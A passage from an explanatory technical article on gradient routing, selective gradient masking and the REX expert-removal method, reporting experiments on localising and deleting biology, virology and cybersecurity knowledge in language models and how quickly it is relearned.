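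They tested this in a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, by routing stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then removing those neurons. When some of the forest stories had no label, removing the neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. The method also worsened performance on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

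The loss measured immediately after deletion can mislead, as an experiment on a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters shows. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had become important for text in general. They then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two of the biology examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This gap is evidence of some localisation, but much less than the immediate rise in loss suggests.

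### Masking the weights' own gradients

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It differs from the earlier method in where it applies the mask. Take one neuron outside the designated region, with input x, activation h = wx and a contribution vh to the output. If g is the gradient at the output, ordinary training calculates:

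gradient for v = g·h
gradient for w = g·v·x
gradient passed back to x through this neuron = g·v·w

Masking the activation's gradient sets g·v to zero at the neuron. The incoming weight w then stops learning from the example, but the outgoing weight v still learns from it, because v's gradient depends only on g and h. The mask also removes the neuron's contribution to the gradients of all earlier layers, which distorts what they learn.

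Selective gradient masking instead computes all the gradients normally, then sets those for w and v to zero before updating the weights. Neither weight changes, and earlier layers receive the correct gradient.

The method treats the training text in three ways, depending on its label:

| Text | Calculating the output | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | whole network | designated region only |
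| Labelled as other subjects | region set to zero | everything outside the region |
| Unlabelled | whole network | whole network |

Setting the region to zero for other subjects trains the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the researchers delete the region by permanently setting its weights to zero, then measure what the network can still do.

### Incomplete labels and relearning

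Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, the region contained one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much Spanish reached the rest of the network.

To measure leakage, they compare the model after deletion with ordinary models trained on the same English text and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering out the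 labelled text would give a leakage of 1, because an ordinary model would still learn from all the unlabelled Spanish.

These small fractions may understate what the rest of the network learned, since a model probably learns far more from the first million tokens of a new language than from the last million. The part that remained after deletion also included the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and were trained on both languages.

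Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, at every level of missing labels. This is encouraging, but the trend covers only an eightfold range of sizes, all far below those of models in general use. The larger models were also trained on more text, while the region stayed the same size.

The researchers measured the gradients unlabelled text produced in a trained model to find out why it did so little harm. Spanish text mostly changed the designated region, as absorption predicts. But the weights outside the region received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so the size of the gradients doesn't fully explain the low leakage.

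The second test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the target. An automatic classifier labeled whole articles, so articles labeled as other subjects could still contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still reach that loss.

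An ordinary model could match the model's grasp of biology after deletion with 1% of the compute, a saving of 99%, compared with 95% and 96% for the two filters. For medicine, chemistry and the environment, the saving was 38%, between 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. For all other subjects, the method lost the equivalent of about 5% of the compute (elsewhere the paper gives 6%), whereas filtering improved the model by freeing compute for those subjects.

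Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the biology tokens it needed to recover an ordinary model's performance on biology:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU scrambles a finished model's internal response to the target subject, and its quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there. The model with the deleted region recovered about as slowly as one that had seen little biology. When the researchers matched the models on general ability, the model with the deleted region resisted relearning about as well as the weakly filtered model, but its loss on biology fell faster at the start. They infer that some of the knowledge had only been hidden.

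Even before the region was deleted, the model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, a gap of 85%. The rest of the network therefore lacked biology partly because the whole model had learned it badly, which is a milder form of the case where both sides of equation (5) are zero. Using a larger region and masking fewer weights reduced the gap before deletion to 30%. The gap after deletion was then 88%, so the model learned biology better, but more of it leaked into the rest of the network.

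### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both masking methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge within models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains them to take over the model's knowledge of biosecurity or cybersecurity, and then removes them.

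The new experts start as copies of the existing experts used more for target text than for ordinary text. The researchers then multiply the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 to weaken them. During further training, target text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text bypasses them. Extra losses train the router to send target text to the new experts and keep other text away.

Much of the target knowledge was still in the model. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. The cleanup is a round of RMU on the remaining experts, and the last column shows the cleaned model's accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

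| Model and subject | Original | After removing experts | After cleanup | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 35.7% |

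Before the cleanup, the models without the new experts kept between 56% and 90% of their original advantage over guessing. For biology in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning restored accuracy almost exactly to its level before the cleanup, even though Jin and colleagues had removed life-science examples from the fine-tuning data. In these two cases, only the losses from removing the experts seem to have lasted.

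Their main result is more favourable because they kept the new experts in place during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. Qwen3.5's accuracy on biology was then 42.8%. The developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the removed experts, so the last column better indicates what that person could recover.

Moving existing knowledge is harder than placing it from the start because a mask only prevents new learning. The original experts in a finished model already contain biology, unlike those in a model trained from scratch, and blocking further updates leaves it there. With gradient masking alone, Intern-S2 still scored 68.4% after the designated experts were removed, compared with 64.3% for the full method. REX depends on the original experts forgetting biology as they train on ordinary text, but that training also reinforces whatever biology the text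 uses. Attention layers, embeddings and the experts that process every token stay frozen during the move, so any biology they contain remains.

Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts store the target knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy on biology from 32.4% to 80.8%. The gain could also arise if the cleanup scrambles how a few early layers respond to target text and the new experts let that text bypass the scrambling. Later layers could then use knowledge that had never moved into the new experts. The comparison before the cleanup avoids this problem, and there the new experts accounted for 18.9 percentage points instead of 48.4.

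### What deletion can test

Deleting the designated region mainly tests whether a concept was learned only there. If a network can no longer do biology tasks after the deletion, and relearns biology as slowly as a network trained without biology data, the rest of the network probably contains little knowledge of biology. Relearning makes the test stricter because it can recover knowledge that remains in the network but can't be used immediately. The comparison with a network trained without biology data is necessary because any network can learn biology eventually.

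This exclusivity differs from I(c; r) = 0. The remaining neurons still receive the text and their activations still vary with it, so they may carry plenty of mutual information about whether a passage concerns viruses. Deletion tests whether the remaining weights can turn that information into good predictions.

A failure after deletion can also come from general damage, as in the virology experiment. Jin and colleagues checked for this in Intern-S2 by removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts. Accuracy on biology fell from 79.4% to 78.9%, compared with 64.3% when they removed the new experts. General knowledge was about equally good in both cases, so the new experts had a specific role in biology.

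Deleting a region is a weak test of its purity. Suppose the biology region also contains a complete copy of the network's knowledge of chemistry. Selective gradient masking trains the rest of the network to handle chemistry without the region, so deleting the copy would do no visible harm. Something similar may happen in Intern-S2. Its new biology experts received 20% of the routing weight for ordinary text, but removing them lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by only one point. To test purity, a researcher would have to probe the region for other subjects or swap its activations between texts.

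Deletion also doesn't show what any single neuron means. The region in the Wikipedia model contained 1,024 MLP neurons across 16 layers, as well as 16 attention heads. Deleting all of them at once gives the same result whether each neuron stands for one idea, such as "cell membrane", or every idea is spread over the whole region. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing many words to many neurons could make a network's representations transparent, as their single channel for "California" did on a small scale. But they suspect that naively giving many concepts their own regions would lead to a high training loss.
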